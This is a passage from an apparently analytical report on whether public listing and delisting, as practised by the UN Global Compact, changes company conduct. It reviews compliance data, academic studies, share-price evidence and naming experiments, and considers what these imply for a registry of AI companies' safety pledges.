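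The Compact publicised its early removals in press releases that gave the numbers and pointed readers to the names. It was quieter about the 2016 removals. Rasche welcomed them as a sign that the Compact took its rules seriously, but complained that nearly three weeks into November its news section had not mentioned them. A company loses little beyond its membership if nobody hears about its removal, even if a publicised removal may affect its share price.

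### How many companies report on time

According to the Compact, 3,288 companies had a report due in the first half of 2013, and 2,233 companies submitted one. If all those reports came from companies that owed one, 68 per cent complied. The Compact expelled 99 of the 1,055 companies that did not report, and the rest had time left under the two-year rule.

Calculating a rate for 2025 takes more guesswork. The UN Global Compact Network Switzerland and Liechtenstein's *Facts & Figures from the 2025 CoP* gives 11,529 submissions worldwide. Dividing that by the total membership of more than 20,000 would understate the rate, at less than 58 per cent, because new members and many subsidiaries owed no report. Adding the companies that failed to report to the number of submissions gives a better estimate of how many reports were due. The UN Global Compact's *Non-Communicating Participants* page listed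 4,515 such companies on 27 August 2025, four weeks after the deadline, and the UN Global Compact still listed 1,735 on 30 December.

The answer depends on whether the 11,529 submissions include late ones:

- If they do, about 13,264 reports were due (11,529 plus the 1,735 still missing in December). Some 66 per cent arrived on time and 87 per cent by the end of the year.
- If they do not, about 16,044 were due (11,529 plus the 4,515 missing in August). Some 72 per cent arrived on time and 89 per cent by the end of the year.

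Both estimates assume that companies lost the non-communicating label by reporting, but some may have resigned instead. They also slightly overstate punctuality, because companies that filed in the first weeks of August had already left the list by the 27th.

It is also unclear whether the 11,529 includes uploaded sustainability reports or only questionnaires. *UNGC CoP 2026* (Coral Andrade, 2026), an article for a sustainability consultancy, states that 70.1 per cent of participants used the questionnaire in 2025. If the total excluded everyone else, the on-time reporting rate would be nearer 80 per cent. That exclusion seems less likely, since the 178 submissions in the total from the Swiss and Liechtenstein network appear to include uploads.

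About seven in ten companies probably reported on time in 2025, much as in 2013, although the Compact now removes the others far sooner. Most late companies eventually respond. Between late August and the end of December 2025, the number of non-communicating participants fell by 2,780, or 62 per cent. The threat of removal probably explains part of this fall, because filing takes little effort and the deadline is public. But some of these companies would have filed eventually without it, and the Compact also emails its members about deadlines. Separating the effect of the threat from that of a reminder would require a comparison with late companies that did not face removal.

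The 2026 round looks similar so far. The UN Global Compact listed 4,923 non-communicating participants on 22 August and 4,694 on 4 September. The participants have until 31 December to file.

### The removals due on 1 January 2026

The UN Global Compact's *The Communication on Progress* stated that companies that had not filed their 2025 reports by 31 December would be delisted on 1 January 2026, but they were not. The UN Global Compact still listed 1,543 non-communicating participants on 15 January and 1,425 on 11 February, when entries still showed the deadline of 31 July 2025.

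The removals seem to have come two months late. Several companies on the June 2026 copy of the delisted list, including the French firm CITWELL and the British firm Helix Global, have a delisting date of 1 March 2026. By 17 April the UN Global Compact had 20,587 names on its delisted list, 1,422 more than on the copy from 2025. That increase is close to the 1,425 companies still waiting in February, which suggests that the Compact removed most of them, although the match is partly coincidental because the list also includes resignations and non-business members.

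There seems to be no public explanation for the delay, which the rules do not provide for. The UN Global Compact Network Malaysia & Brunei had told its members to expect "no grace period and extensions". Another 310 names left the non-communicating list between 30 December and 11 February. If those companies filed reports, the Compact was still accepting them well after its final date. The Compact had also extended the previous round's submission deadline, from 31 July to 5 August 2024, but many entries on the delisted list are dated 1 January 2025, so those removals apparently happened on schedule.

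A two-month delay does little harm in itself. An administrative backlog is a more likely cause than leniency, because most of the companies were obscure and had little power to bargain for extra time. But an automatic rule is supposed to make removal certain, and a company watching the list in early 2026 would have learned that the final deadline was flexible.

### Which companies leave

*Which Firms Leave Multi‐stakeholder Initiatives* found that small companies and late adopters were more likely to leave. The published study is more reliable on late adopters than the earlier draft, which contradicts it.

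In the first years of delisting, companies were also less likely to be removed if they came from countries with well-functioning public institutions, even though the Compact applied the same rule everywhere. The same was true, to a lesser extent, of companies from countries whose businesses invest heavily abroad. Laws, lenders or foreign customers may already require similar reports from these companies, which would make the Compact's report easier to produce.

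The rules make reporting easier for large companies. A multinational that already publishes a sustainability report can upload it, and one report from the parent covers every linked subsidiary. Many small companies have no such report to upload. Among the small and medium-sized participants in Switzerland and Liechtenstein, 42 per cent do no sustainability reporting besides the CoP.

The high share of small companies among those delisted is therefore weak evidence about which companies behave badly. A ten-person firm can be delisted because its only sustainability manager quit, while a mining group with a poor safety record can stay listed because it has a full reporting department. It is also hard to tell how many small companies felt removal as a penalty. Some had probably lost interest and let their membership lapse because that took less effort than writing to resign.

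The Compact's record is a weak guide to how delisting would work for AI companies. The signatories of the AI pledges include some of the largest companies in the world, which could easily produce an annual report, so they would probably comply with a reporting rule backed by removal better than the Compact's members do. But the Compact's thousands of removals mostly involved little-known companies, so they don't show that a registrar would remove a famous one, or that a famous company would make expensive changes to its practices to avoid removal.

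### Whether any company has lost its place over its conduct

No confirmed case has come to light of the Compact delisting a company for abusing its principles. The announcements from 2008 to 2014 all concern missing reports. Such a case may still exist, because the *Delisted Participants* page lists each participant's name, sector, type, country and date of removal, but not the reason. The Compact's rules call for its website to give the reason too, so finding out would probably require checking the individual records of more than 20,000 former participants.

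The UN Global Compact (2017) came closest to removing companies over conduct when it announced that, from 15 October of that year, it would delist tobacco companies whatever they reported. It was excluding them for their product under new conditions of entry, not for breaking a promise, and they could stay only by leaving the tobacco business. The decision does show that the Compact will exclude a whole class of established companies when the test is simple and public. This test was simple because it is much easier to establish that a company makes cigarettes than that it has abused human rights.

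Other grounds for delisting in the handbook relate more closely to a company's conduct. The Compact can delist a company that gave false information when it applied, persistently misused the UN's name, or was removed from the UN's list of approved suppliers. In the last case, the Compact relies on an investigation and decision by another part of the UN. In the abuse procedure, it similarly relies on a court judgment or an admission to establish the facts.

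## Studies comparing Global Compact members with non-members

Several researchers have compared Global Compact members with companies that never joined, to try to find out whether the members that stayed treated their workers better or polluted less. The delisting figures don't measure this, because they show only how many companies stopped reporting.

### The selection problem

Companies decide whether to join the Compact, so a difference between members and non-members could have existed before the members joined. Researchers call this the selection problem. Responsible companies may be keener to join, but so may a mining company that campaigners have been criticising.

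Perez, Cohen and Schreiber (2018), in *Governance through global networks and corporate signaling*, studied 31,987 companies and 61 international responsibility schemes, and found that sustainability performance and membership were positively correlated. The correlation alone cannot establish whether the schemes improved the companies or companies that already performed well joined more schemes.

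Following the same companies over time removes part of the difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average number of recorded problems per company rose from 1.0 to 1.8 among companies that joined and from 0.3 to 0.5 among others over the same years. A difference-in-differences calculation subtracts the others' increase of 0.2 from the joiners' increase of 0.8, leaving 0.6 as the estimated effect of joining.

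The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the two groups, such as joiners coming from dirtier industries, and any trend common to both. It does not remove changes that affected only the joiners at about the time they joined. If a company sees a scandal coming and joins the year before it breaks, the scandal will be counted as an effect of joining.

### Cheap and costly conduct at American companies

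Berliner and Prakash applied this method and two others to 2,950 publicly traded American companies from 2000 to 2010. Only 42 of them had joined the Compact by the end of 2009, and the Compact eventually delisted four of those for not reporting.

Berliner and Prakash measured conduct with the KLD ratings, in which analysts marked each company yes or no every year on a list of strengths and concerns. Nine strengths and 11 concerns covered the environment and human rights. Most of the strengths were easy to acquire, such as having a human rights policy or a pollution-prevention programme, and a company could earn one even if its programme achieved little. The concerns included heavy emissions, operations in Burma and major recent controversies over labour standards at suppliers, and a company usually had to change how it did business to get rid of one. Berliner and Prakash cite Chatterji,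 Levine and Toffel, who found that KLD's environmental concerns tracked companies' actual pollution and regulatory compliance, while the strengths did not.

Companies that joined the Global Compact had more strengths and more concerns than other companies even before joining, and both rose further afterwards. The table gives the estimated effect of membership in standard deviations, a measure of how widely companies' scores vary.

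| Comparison | Strengths | Concerns (higher is worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Members and non-members, no correction for selection | +2.43 | +1.45 |
| Difference-in-differences | +1.45 | +0.71 |
| The same, with non-members of similar size and profit | +0.96 | +0.49 |
| The same, with non-members also from the same sector | +0.89 | +0.36 |
| Instrumental variables | +5.08 | +3.53 |

The difference-in-differences result amounts to about 1.1 extra strengths and 0.5 extra concerns per member. Half a concern is a large change on this scale because 83 per cent of the companies had no recorded concerns.

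Selection explains much of the raw gap. Comparing each company with its own past halves the estimate for concerns. The estimate halves again, to 0.36, when Berliner and Prakash match each joiner with five non-joiners of similar sales and profits in the same sector, and is then barely statistically significant at the usual level.

The instrumental-variables method requires a factor, called an instrument, that makes companies more likely to join but does not otherwise affect their conduct. Berliner and Prakash used two: the share of American companies in the same sector that had already joined, and the number of members in that sector in seven other countries. They reasoned that companies copy their peers. Their resulting estimates are several times larger than the others, which is a reason to distrust them. If campaigners target the oil industry, for example, more oil companies may join, and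 analysts may also record more concerns about the whole industry. Berliner and Prakash report that the two instruments passed a test of consistency with each other, but both depend on the sector and could share this flaw.

Another model, which treats the ratings as counts, showed no clear change in strengths and about 18 per cent more concerns, though the evidence for the increase was weak.

Berliner and Prakash conclude that members shirk strategically, taking cheap steps and avoiding expensive ones. Concerns did not fall after companies joined in any of their models, so the finding that members failed to improve on costly conduct is fairly secure, but the finding that they got worse is less so. The incentive view predicts that members will not improve, but gives no obvious reason for them to get worse. Some companies may have joined because they expected trouble, or analysts may have scrutinized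 members more closely. Berliner and Prakash tested for extra scrutiny and found none where concerns were involved, but that test could not account for fixed differences between companies.

A similar gap between easy and demanding steps appears in more recent data. According to the UN Global Compact, more than 90 per cent of participating companies had human rights policies in their 2024 reports, but only 18 per cent conducted impact assessments. These figures are self-reported and include no non-members, so they don't show whether membership made any difference.

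Many signatories of the AI pledges are large American companies with publicly traded shares, like those in Berliner and Prakash's sample, and the pledges also cover both cheap and costly conduct. These similarities are good reason to doubt that a list without checks would produce costly conduct. They don't show how much AI companies would shirk, because the Compact's principles and costs are so different. There is also no long-running record yet of AI companies' internal decisions comparable to the pollution data that support KLD's ratings.

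### Answering accusations in public

Thrall (2021), in *Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responses to Stakeholder Complaints*, argued that earlier researchers had measured the wrong things. Finding more policies and reports among members is unsurprising because these are easy to produce, and so is finding no quick improvement in conditions at suppliers, which are hard to change. Ford, a Compact member, buys from more than 4,400 facilities in over 60 countries. This criticism applies to some of Berliner and Prakash's concerns more than others, since a company has much more control over its own emissions than over a supplier's factory.

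Thrall looked instead at whether companies answer accusations in public. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-governmental organisation, searches for allegations that a company has left unanswered, many of them from unions and small campaign groups. It asks the company for a response and publishes the reply or reports that there was none. Thrall analysed 1,515 of these requests, sent between 2004 and 2018 to companies among the world's 2,000 largest publicly traded firms. The companies answered 78 per cent of them.

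Members answered about 20 percentage points more often than non-members. Much of that gap remained when Thrall compared the same companies before and after joining and adjusted for the year, company size, earlier accusations and the freedom of campaign groups in the countries involved. On this most cautious estimate, members were 14.6 percentage points more likely to answer (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 24.0).

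Members might still have received accusations that were easier to answer. To check this, Thrall used 81 claims that each accused at least four companies of the same thing. The Resource Centre writes to every company named in such a claim. Among companies facing the same claim, members were about 22 percentage points more likely to reply. For example, when Doctors Without Borders criticised companies over access to medicine, 10 of 11 members answered, compared with two of five non-members. But non-members were more likely to answer a claim from the campaign group Dream for Darfur, with 12 of 14 replying, compared with two of three members.

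This test holds the accusation constant, but too few companies in the smaller sample changed their membership to compare each company with its own past. Thrall therefore thinks the test slightly overstates the difference. Instrumental variables, this time using membership rates in a company's home country and sector, gave estimates of 20 to 33 points. Thrall still does not claim that joining caused companies to answer, because a decision to become more open could have led them to do both.

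A public answer is riskier than a policy statement because it draws attention to an accusation that might otherwise have stayed obscure. Thrall gives the example of Daewoo International, a Korean trading company that acknowledged using Uzbek cotton and described its efforts against forced labour. Within about two weeks, its share price fell to its lowest in several months, although Thrall does not separate the effect of the answer from other causes. The jeweller Tiffany replied to a similar request in 2005 by defending its imports of Burmese gems as legal. Campaigners reacted, and two days later the company announced that it would stop importing them.

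Thrall counts an answer as a response whether it leads to a change in conduct, as Tiffany's did, or is a flat denial. The measure therefore captures a company's willingness to answer its critics, which management can change quickly, but not whether working conditions improved.

Thrall argues that the UN's name makes answering a request less risky, because a member can present the problem as a lapse by an otherwise responsible company. The shipping company Maersk ignored a request in 2007, joined the Compact in 2009, and answered the next request in 2010. Its answer mentioned its membership, which had little to do with the accusation. Thrall doubts that learning explains the pattern, because the analysis counts companies as members from their first year, before they have had much time to learn.

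The Resource Centre's role matters for an AI registry because the Centre, rather than the Compact, found the accusations, asked companies to respond and reported which ones did not reply. Without someone doing this work, a list of signatories might produce no extra answers. Most of the accusations were also obscure, whereas journalists already press the largest AI companies about accusations against them. A host with less standing than the UN may also offer signatories less protection from criticism.

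### Companies that stay off the list

Berliner and Prakash had to correct for selection to isolate the effect of membership, as did Thrall. Kayser, Maxwell and Toffel (2014) studied selection itself in *Supply chain screening without certification*. They examined 2,043 companies with headquarters in 42 countries and found that companies whose public disclosures misrepresented their performance were less likely to join the Compact, particularly if they were small. They attributed this to fear of scrutiny.

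An earlier version, *Using the Threat of Scrutiny to Make Weak Voluntary Programs a Clearer Signal* (2013), sets out the method for a slightly smaller sample of 2,019 companies, of which 109 joined between 2004 and 2008. The measure of misleading disclosure relies on estimates by Trucost, an environmental data company:

Misleading disclosure = share of relevant indicators disclosed − share of estimated environmental damage those indicators cover

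Suppose ten indicators, such as water use and carbon emissions, are relevant to a company. It publishes figures for eight of them, which account for only 20 per cent of the damage it does, so it looks more open than it is. Its score is the share of indicators it publishes minus the share of damage they account for, or 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

In a typical year, 1.73 per cent of the companies that had not yet joined the Global Compact did so. A company whose disclosures were one standard deviation more misleading had a 1.19 per cent chance of joining, about a third lower. The deterrent was stronger in countries with strict financial reporting standards and almost absent where those standards were weak.

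A public list can screen companies without auditing them if joining attracts attention that is more dangerous to some companies than to others. In an invented example, membership is worth $3 million to a company, which would lose $20 million if critics discovered that its reports were misleading. For a small company that nobody watches, joining might raise the chance of discovery from 5 to 25 per cent. The added risk costs it $4 million on average, so it stays out. A famous company might already face a 60 per cent chance, which joining raises to 65. Its added risk costs $1 million on average, so it joins. An honest company of any size can join without this risk. The reasoning follows Kayser and colleagues, who argue that scrutiny after joining reveals little new about companies that are already prominent.

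These studies found that the Global Compact screens companies by how openly they report, but still admits many that do harm. Companies that caused more environmental damage were more likely to join than cleaner ones. The screening is also imperfect. Kayser and colleagues cite Kell's remark that he believed 85 per cent of participants were not truly committed to making improvements.

Fear of scrutiny is also only one possible reason for the pattern. A company that publishes selective figures may simply have a weak reporting department and not want to produce an annual report. Activists should be the main source of scrutiny, so the deterrent should be stronger in countries with more environmental groups. It was not significantly stronger in the 2013 version, but the 2014 version reports support for this prediction too. By the 2016 revision of *Signaling without Certification*, the sample had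 grown to nearly 2,600 companies in 44 countries, and the emphasis had moved from honest disclosure to environmental management capabilities. The general idea survived the revisions, but the finding about activists looks less settled than the others.

This research is the least useful of the three for a list of a few large AI companies. The 2013 sample leaves out software, computer services and internet companies. More importantly, the mechanism works best on companies that nobody is watching, and most of the AI signatories are already prominent. The mechanism might still help if a registry grew to include small developers, some of which might prefer not to invite questions about their testing.

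### Whether the findings conflict

Most of the apparent disagreement among these studies comes from treating openness and conduct as the same question. A company can report its pollution openly and answer its critics while continuing to pollute. Kayser and colleagues found that companies that joined the Global Compact were already more open before joining, and Thrall found that members were more willing to answer accusations. Berliner and Prakash found no improvement in the underlying problems.

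Critics accuse companies of "bluewashing", or using the UN's blue flag to cover poor conduct. Thrall argues that if companies joined for that purpose, members should not become more willing to discuss accusations. But Thrall explains this willingness by saying that membership reduces the damage an accusation does to a company's reputation, which is close to what the critics allege. Members could answer accusations more often and still be bluewashing if their answers consist mainly of pointing to their UN membership.

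Thrall's findings may also explain part of Berliner and Prakash's. If members answer accusations more often, and answers make accusations better known, analysts will find more controversies to record about members even when their conduct has not changed. Consistent with this, Berliner and Prakash estimate that human rights concerns, which include publicised controversies, rose by 1.02 standard deviations after firms joined, more than twice the 0.46 rise in environmental concerns. This evidence is indirect, and greater publicity would not explain why concerns failed to fall.

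### Companies with and without public shareholders

In a newer study, *Do Corporate Social Responsibility Engagements Lead to Real Environmental, Social, and Governance Impact?*, Jun Li and Andrew Wu used the RepRisk database to count harmful incidents at companies around the world from 2007 to 2015. Companies without publicly traded shares had significantly fewer incidents after joining the Compact, but publicly traded companies did not improve. Li and Wu tested whether selective entry or differences in media coverage could explain this contrast and concluded that neither could.

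Berliner and Prakash, like Thrall, studied only publicly traded companies, so they could not have seen the improvement among other companies. Together, the findings suggest that large publicly traded companies became more willing to answer accusations after joining but gave their critics no less to complain about.

Li and Wu attribute this to a conflict between shareholders and everyone else affected by the company. *Private companies more likely to embrace corporate responsibility* (Kosdrosky, 2017) summarises their argument that short-term market pressure keeps publicly traded companies from spending enough on their promises. Those with well-known consumer brands were an exception, because the market gives them a reason to follow through.

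It is unclear which group the AI companies resemble. Google, Meta and Microsoft have public shareholders, but they also have some of the world's best-known consumer brands. A privately held AI company may still have investors who want it to release models quickly. Li and Wu's results count against the strongest version of the incentive view, since some companies improved under a scheme that checked almost nothing. But the results give a registrar no reason to expect the same improvement from a company under heavy pressure to compete.

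Repeating these studies on AI companies would be difficult. Sixteen of the 20 Seoul signatories joined at the same time, so joining dates vary too little to help separate the effect of signing from other changes in the industry that year. Thrall's comparison of companies facing the same accusation would be the easiest to adapt. A researcher could put one question to every major developer and compare the answers of Paris Call signatories with those of non-signatories. But with only nine companies on the Dutch list, a single reply would change the signatories' response rate by 11 percentage points.

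## Market studies and experiments on public naming

The threat of removal can influence a company only if investors, customers, employees or officials care when a registrar names it. Researchers have measured some of these reactions, mostly through share prices. Two of the strongest studies of publicity examine American workplace safety and tax collection rather than voluntary programmes.

### How an event study works

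Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news changed a company's share price. They measure how closely the share followed the market before the news, then use that pattern to predict its return on each day around the news. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted one, and the sum of abnormal returns over several days is the cumulative abnormal return.

Suppose a company's share price normally moves 1.2 per cent for every 1 per cent move in the market, and a registrar names the company on day 0. The numbers in the table are invented.

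| Day | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.5% | −0.1% |
| −1 | −1.0% | −1.2% | −1.5% | −0.3% |
| 0 | +1.0% | +1.2% | +0.4% | −0.8% |
| +1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.5% | −0.5% |
| +2 | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.7% | +0.1% |
| Total | +1.0% | +1.2% | −0.4% | −1.6% |

The share fell by 0.4 per cent over the five days, but the market was rising, so the share should have gained 1.2 per cent. The cumulative abnormal return is therefore −1.6 per cent.

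A poor sales report in the same week could also explain the fall, so economists average the result over many companies to make unrelated news mostly cancel out. This works less well if every company has its event on the same day. The Global Compact now labels all late companies on 1 August, so anything else that hurt the shares of small exporters that day, for example, could be mistaken for an effect of the label.

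The news must also be new to investors, because if they already know that a company has missed its deadline, the price will have moved before the five days begin and the estimate will be too small. *Market Perceptions of ESG Reputational Risk in the US Pharmaceutical Industry* (Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,720 damaging incidents at 116 American drug companies and found that share prices had begun to fall before the media reports appeared.

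### Share prices when companies miss a report

Amer's *The Penalization of Non-Communicating UN Global Compact's Companies by Investors* applied the method to publicly traded companies that had failed to report to the Compact. Their cumulative abnormal return averaged −1.6 per cent over five trading days around the event.

The event in Amer's study is the non-communicating label, not the later delisting, so the result doesn't show what delisting costs a company. Delisting might cause a further fall, or none if investors had expected it since the label appeared.

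For a company worth $10 billion, a fall of 1.6 per cent is a loss of $160 million, far more than an annual report costs to write. If managers expected such a loss, very few listed companies would miss the deadline, yet investors counted more than 100 that had done so in January 2009. Perhaps the managers didn't know that investors were watching. Or investors may have been reacting to something else. A company that is short of money or between chief executives is more likely to miss a report, and its shares may be falling for those reasons.

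*Glass Houses?* (Janney, Dess and Forlani, 2009), a study of 175 companies from around the world, also found a negative market reaction when companies failed to complete the annual report. The agreement between the two studies makes it more likely that missing a report coincides with a fall in the share price, though the same companies may appear in both.

The size of the fall Amer estimates is harder to believe, because investors often react less to much worse news. Akyildirim and colleagues cite Capelle-Blancard and Petit's analysis of about 33,000 news items on companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct, in which bad news brought an average abnormal return of about −0.1 per cent. They also cite a review of studies of environmental incidents, in which the average immediate fall was about 2 per cent but the median was only 0.6 per cent.

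Investors seem to react especially little to the abuses that several of the Compact's principles forbid. *Violating United Nations Global Compact Principles* (Borisova and Rockinger, 2016) studied news from 2009 to 2015 of companies breaching the principles. Share prices fell on the day of the news, and the fall lasted in cases of pollution, bribery or complicity in abuses, which carry heavier legal and economic consequences. It did not clearly last in cases of child labour, forced labour, discrimination or violations of workers' freedom to organise. *Are Firms Penalized for Their Involvement in Human Rights Violations* (Engelen, 2025) found that accusations of human rights violations had no stock market effect.

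Investors who ignore an accusation of forced labour are unlikely to sell a company's shares just because its report on forced labour is late. More likely, they inferred something about the company's management from the missing report, or other bad news arrived at the same time. Amer suggests that investors may be able to push members into keeping the Compact's principles, but the share-price evidence supports a narrower claim, that investors give companies some reason to report on time.

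### Whether investors value joining

Janney and colleagues found that investors reacted positively when companies headquartered in Europe joined the Compact and negatively when American companies did. In the compliance condition, this means that V, the value of being on the list, was above zero for the European companies and apparently below zero for the American ones, at least to shareholders. A company whose shareholders dislike its membership has little reason to fear their reaction to its delisting.

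Evidence from other countries is closer to the European result. *The impact of the United Nations global compact on firm performance* (Orzes, Moretto and colleagues, 2020) describes two studies, of 146 Canadian and 244 French companies, in which investors valued membership positively. The paper's own study of 810 listed companies used company accounts rather than share prices, and found that joining raised sales growth and profitability but had no significant effect on labour productivity. The effect on sales varied with national conditions, and the effect on profitability varied with whether the company supplied the UN.

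Orzes and colleagues use signalling theory to explain the value of membership. In this theory, customers can learn something about a company from its membership only if joining is easier for responsible companies than for irresponsible ones. The Compact may not meet this condition, because an irresponsible company may be able to file an unaudited report just as easily. The UN's name may still impress some customers, which would help sales without any change in the company's conduct.

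The negative reaction to American companies joining the Compact is the more relevant result, because most of the companies on the Seoul list are American. But that reaction dates from the Compact's first decade, and investors may judge an AI safety pledge differently from a UN pledge about labour and human rights.

### Letters from investors

In January 2008, a coalition of investors with about $2.13 trillion in assets wrote to the chief executives of 103 Global Compact members in more than 30 countries, according to Aviva's *Institutional investors engage with United Nations Global Compact participants* (2008). The coalition praised the leading companies and pressed those that were behind on their reports to submit them.

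The coalition wrote again in January 2009, this time to 130 major listed companies. CSRwire (2009) reported that the coalition praised 25 of them, including Air France and Starbucks, and identified more than 100 as laggards. The laggards included Gap, the luxury group LVMH and the British water company Severn Trent.

All three later reported, as did the mining company BHP Billiton. UN Global Compact's *Investors Step Up Pressure on Corporate Responsibility Reporting* gives a response rate among laggards of 33 per cent for the 2008 letters and 47.6 per cent (50 of 105 companies) for the 2009 letters.

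The remaining 55 companies in the 2009 round probably lost their membership. In February 2010, the Financial Times reported that the Compact had delisted 55 companies for failing to report the year before, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Companies fail UN's Global Compact*. If these were the same companies, slightly more than half of the laggards let the Compact remove them even after some of the world's largest investors had written to their chief executives.

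It is unclear how many of the others reported because of the letters. The investors wrote to all the laggards they had identified, so there was no similar group to compare them with. Late companies often file eventually, as most of those in 2025 seem to have done before the end of the year. The response rates of 33 and 47.6 per cent may therefore be no higher than they would have been without the letters.

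The number of laggards the coalition identified fell from 105 in 2009 to 86 in 2010. By 2012 it was writing to only 25 non-communicating companies, out of 116 in all, according to the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), the UN-backed investor network its members belonged to. PRI staff and investors then emailed or telephoned each of the 25, and sometimes asked the Compact's local networks to find the right person. The decline could reflect this follow-up, but delisting had also removed many of the companies that never replied.

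A second group of letters asked companies to join. 3BL Media's *Investors Step Up Pressure on Corporate Responsibility Reporting* credits them with 108 new members by November 2009, a quarter of the listed companies that had joined over the previous year. By November 2011 the total had reached 211, according to the UN Global Compact. Some of these companies would presumably have joined anyway, but the letters seem to have made some difference, since many of the companies they targeted joined.

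An investor coalition could send similar letters to companies that are late in reporting to an AI registry, at little cost. The registrar would have to publish which companies were late, because the investors in these campaigns relied on the Compact's own records. The letters asked for reports, though, and the investors did not check whether the companies that replied had changed their conduct.

### A stock index that drew on the Compact

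A list can also become more valuable when another institution starts to use it. In April 2019, the ratings company S&P launched the S&P 500 ESG Index, which includes large American companies that meet certain environmental, social and governance standards. Investment funds that track an index buy shares in its companies, so inclusion can raise a company's share price. By the end of 2022, funds holding more than $8.5 billion tracked the ESG index.

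Elliott and Ko used the launch to test whether outside demand leads companies to join the Compact. They followed 1,304 companies, each worth at least $5.3 billion in 2016, over 30 quarters from early 2016 to mid-2023. American companies were the treated group because only they could qualify for the index, and foreign companies were the comparison group.

They estimate that an otherwise average American company's chance of being a member in a given quarter rose from 6.15 per cent before April 2019 to 10.63 per cent afterwards, or by about 4.5 percentage points. This measure covers both joining and staying. The index can't account for the whole increase, because foreign companies also became more likely to be members, by a factor of 1.21 compared with 1.74 for American companies. If the American figure had risen only by the foreign factor, it would have reached about 7.4 per cent, which leaves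 roughly 3 points that the index might explain.

The result depends on measuring growth relative to each group's starting level. The coefficients in Elliott and Ko's simplest model imply that membership rose from about 34 to 42 per cent among foreign companies and from about 6 to 12 per cent among American ones. In percentage points, foreign membership grew more, by 7.6 points against 5.2. Proportional growth is a reasonable measure when one group starts from such a low base, but a finding that changes direction with the choice of scale is fragile. The published margins of error also appear to be calculated as if a company's 30 quarters were independent observations, although few companies join or leave in any one quarter, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

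Another limitation is that Elliott and Ko measured whether companies joined the Compact, while the index rewarded alignment with the Compact's principles. S&P at first excluded companies that scored in the bottom 5 per cent for alignment, using scores from an outside data company, so a company could score well without joining and a member could score badly. Membership became an indicator in S&P's questionnaire only in 2022. Companies may have joined in 2019 because they expected membership to help their scores, but the index did not require it.

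The underlying idea is still sound. Outside use raises V in the compliance condition, because a removed company would lose something definite even if the public never noticed. Elliott and Ko add that a host in this position may be able to tighten its rules without losing many members. But outside use also makes mistakes more harmful and would give companies more reason to fight removal. And if the outside institution checks only whether a company is a member, it rewards signing and reporting on time but gives no extra reward for fulfilling commitments.

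### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The market studies measure how others react to news about a company, whereas Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, measured how companies behaved after the authorities publicly named a nearby company. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, inspects less than 1 per cent of workplaces a year. In 2009 its regional offices began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to fines above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others.

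The cutoff allowed a comparison close to a random experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, except that OSHA is more likely to publicise the larger fine. OSHA had not announced the rule, so employers had no reason to aim for a fine just under the cutoff, and Johnson found no sign that fines clustered there. Workplaces on both sides had received similar fines, so the comparison separates the effect of publicity from that of the punishment.

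OSHA did not follow its press-release rule strictly. In the 2017 version of the study, Johnson estimated that crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by 26 percentage points. Later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector and within 5 kilometres found 0.45 fewer violations on average if the first fine had been above the cutoff. Because the cutoff changed whether there was a press release in only about a quarter of cases, the effect of each release is estimated by dividing 0.45 by 0.26. This gives about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, a drop of 73 per cent from the 2.4 that inspectors otherwise found.

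Workplaces in other sectors did not improve, even those close by. Johnson also tested cutoffs at other amounts, where no effect was expected, and found none. Serious accidents fell too. Among neighbouring workplaces in the same sector, inspections prompted by a death or by several workers going to hospital were 47 per cent less frequent if the first fine had been above the cutoff. Such accidents are rare, so this estimate is less certain than the one for violations.

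The 2017 version estimated that one press release had the same effect as at least 40 inspections, and the published version raised the figure to 210. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2022), a set of slides on the study, describes effects on workplaces up to 50 kilometres away, so the larger figure probably reflects the wider area. By either estimate, a press release cost far less than getting the same effect through inspections.

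*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that OSHA press releases improved workplaces only where labour unions were strong. The releases also had more effect in places with active local newspapers. Johnson concludes that employers worried mainly about how their workers would react, since workers with enough bargaining power could use the bad publicity to demand safer conditions. Customers may have mattered too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy gives the example of a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after an OSHA press release about it.

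Neighbouring workplaces improved at least as much on violations that the press releases did not describe as on those they did. This counts against the alternative explanation that managers learned from the releases that OSHA was cracking down on particular hazards, because the workplaces should then have improved most on the violations described.

Johnson's study is the best evidence that naming one company can change how others behave, and it found changes in conduct rather than paperwork. But OSHA named companies only after its inspectors had found violations and imposed fines. A registrar that removes a company for a missing report has established much less. The study also cannot show how well publicity works without a regulator, because every workplace it compared was already subject to one.

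### Letters to people who owed tax

Twenty-three American states were publishing the names of people and businesses with unpaid taxes when Perez-Truglia and Troiano ran the experiment in *Shaming Tax Delinquents* (2015). They sent letters with randomly varied contents to 34,334 individuals on the lists of Kansas, Kentucky and Wisconsin, who together owed about half a billion dollars.

All the letters mentioned the public list. Some recipients learned that their neighbours were also receiving letters about it, and the others learned that they were the only person in their area to receive one. The first group therefore had more reason to think that people nearby would find out about their debts. The researchers wrote only to neighbours who were on the list themselves, but the letter did not mention this.

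Among the quarter of recipients who owed the least, between $250 and $2,273, the extra visibility raised the share who had paid after ten weeks by 2.1 percentage points, about a fifth of the average payment rate. It had almost no effect on everyone else. A reminder of the financial penalties for late payment raised the payment rate by 0.7 points whatever the size of the debt. Information about how much the neighbours owed made no difference.

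Perez-Truglia and Troiano think people will pay only so much to protect their reputation with their neighbours. Financial penalties grow with the debt, because states charge interest on the whole amount, but embarrassment doesn't. The compliance condition implies a similar limit for promises that are expensive to keep. People with large debts may also differ in other ways, such as being unable to pay, so the experiment does not prove that the size of the debt explains their behaviour.

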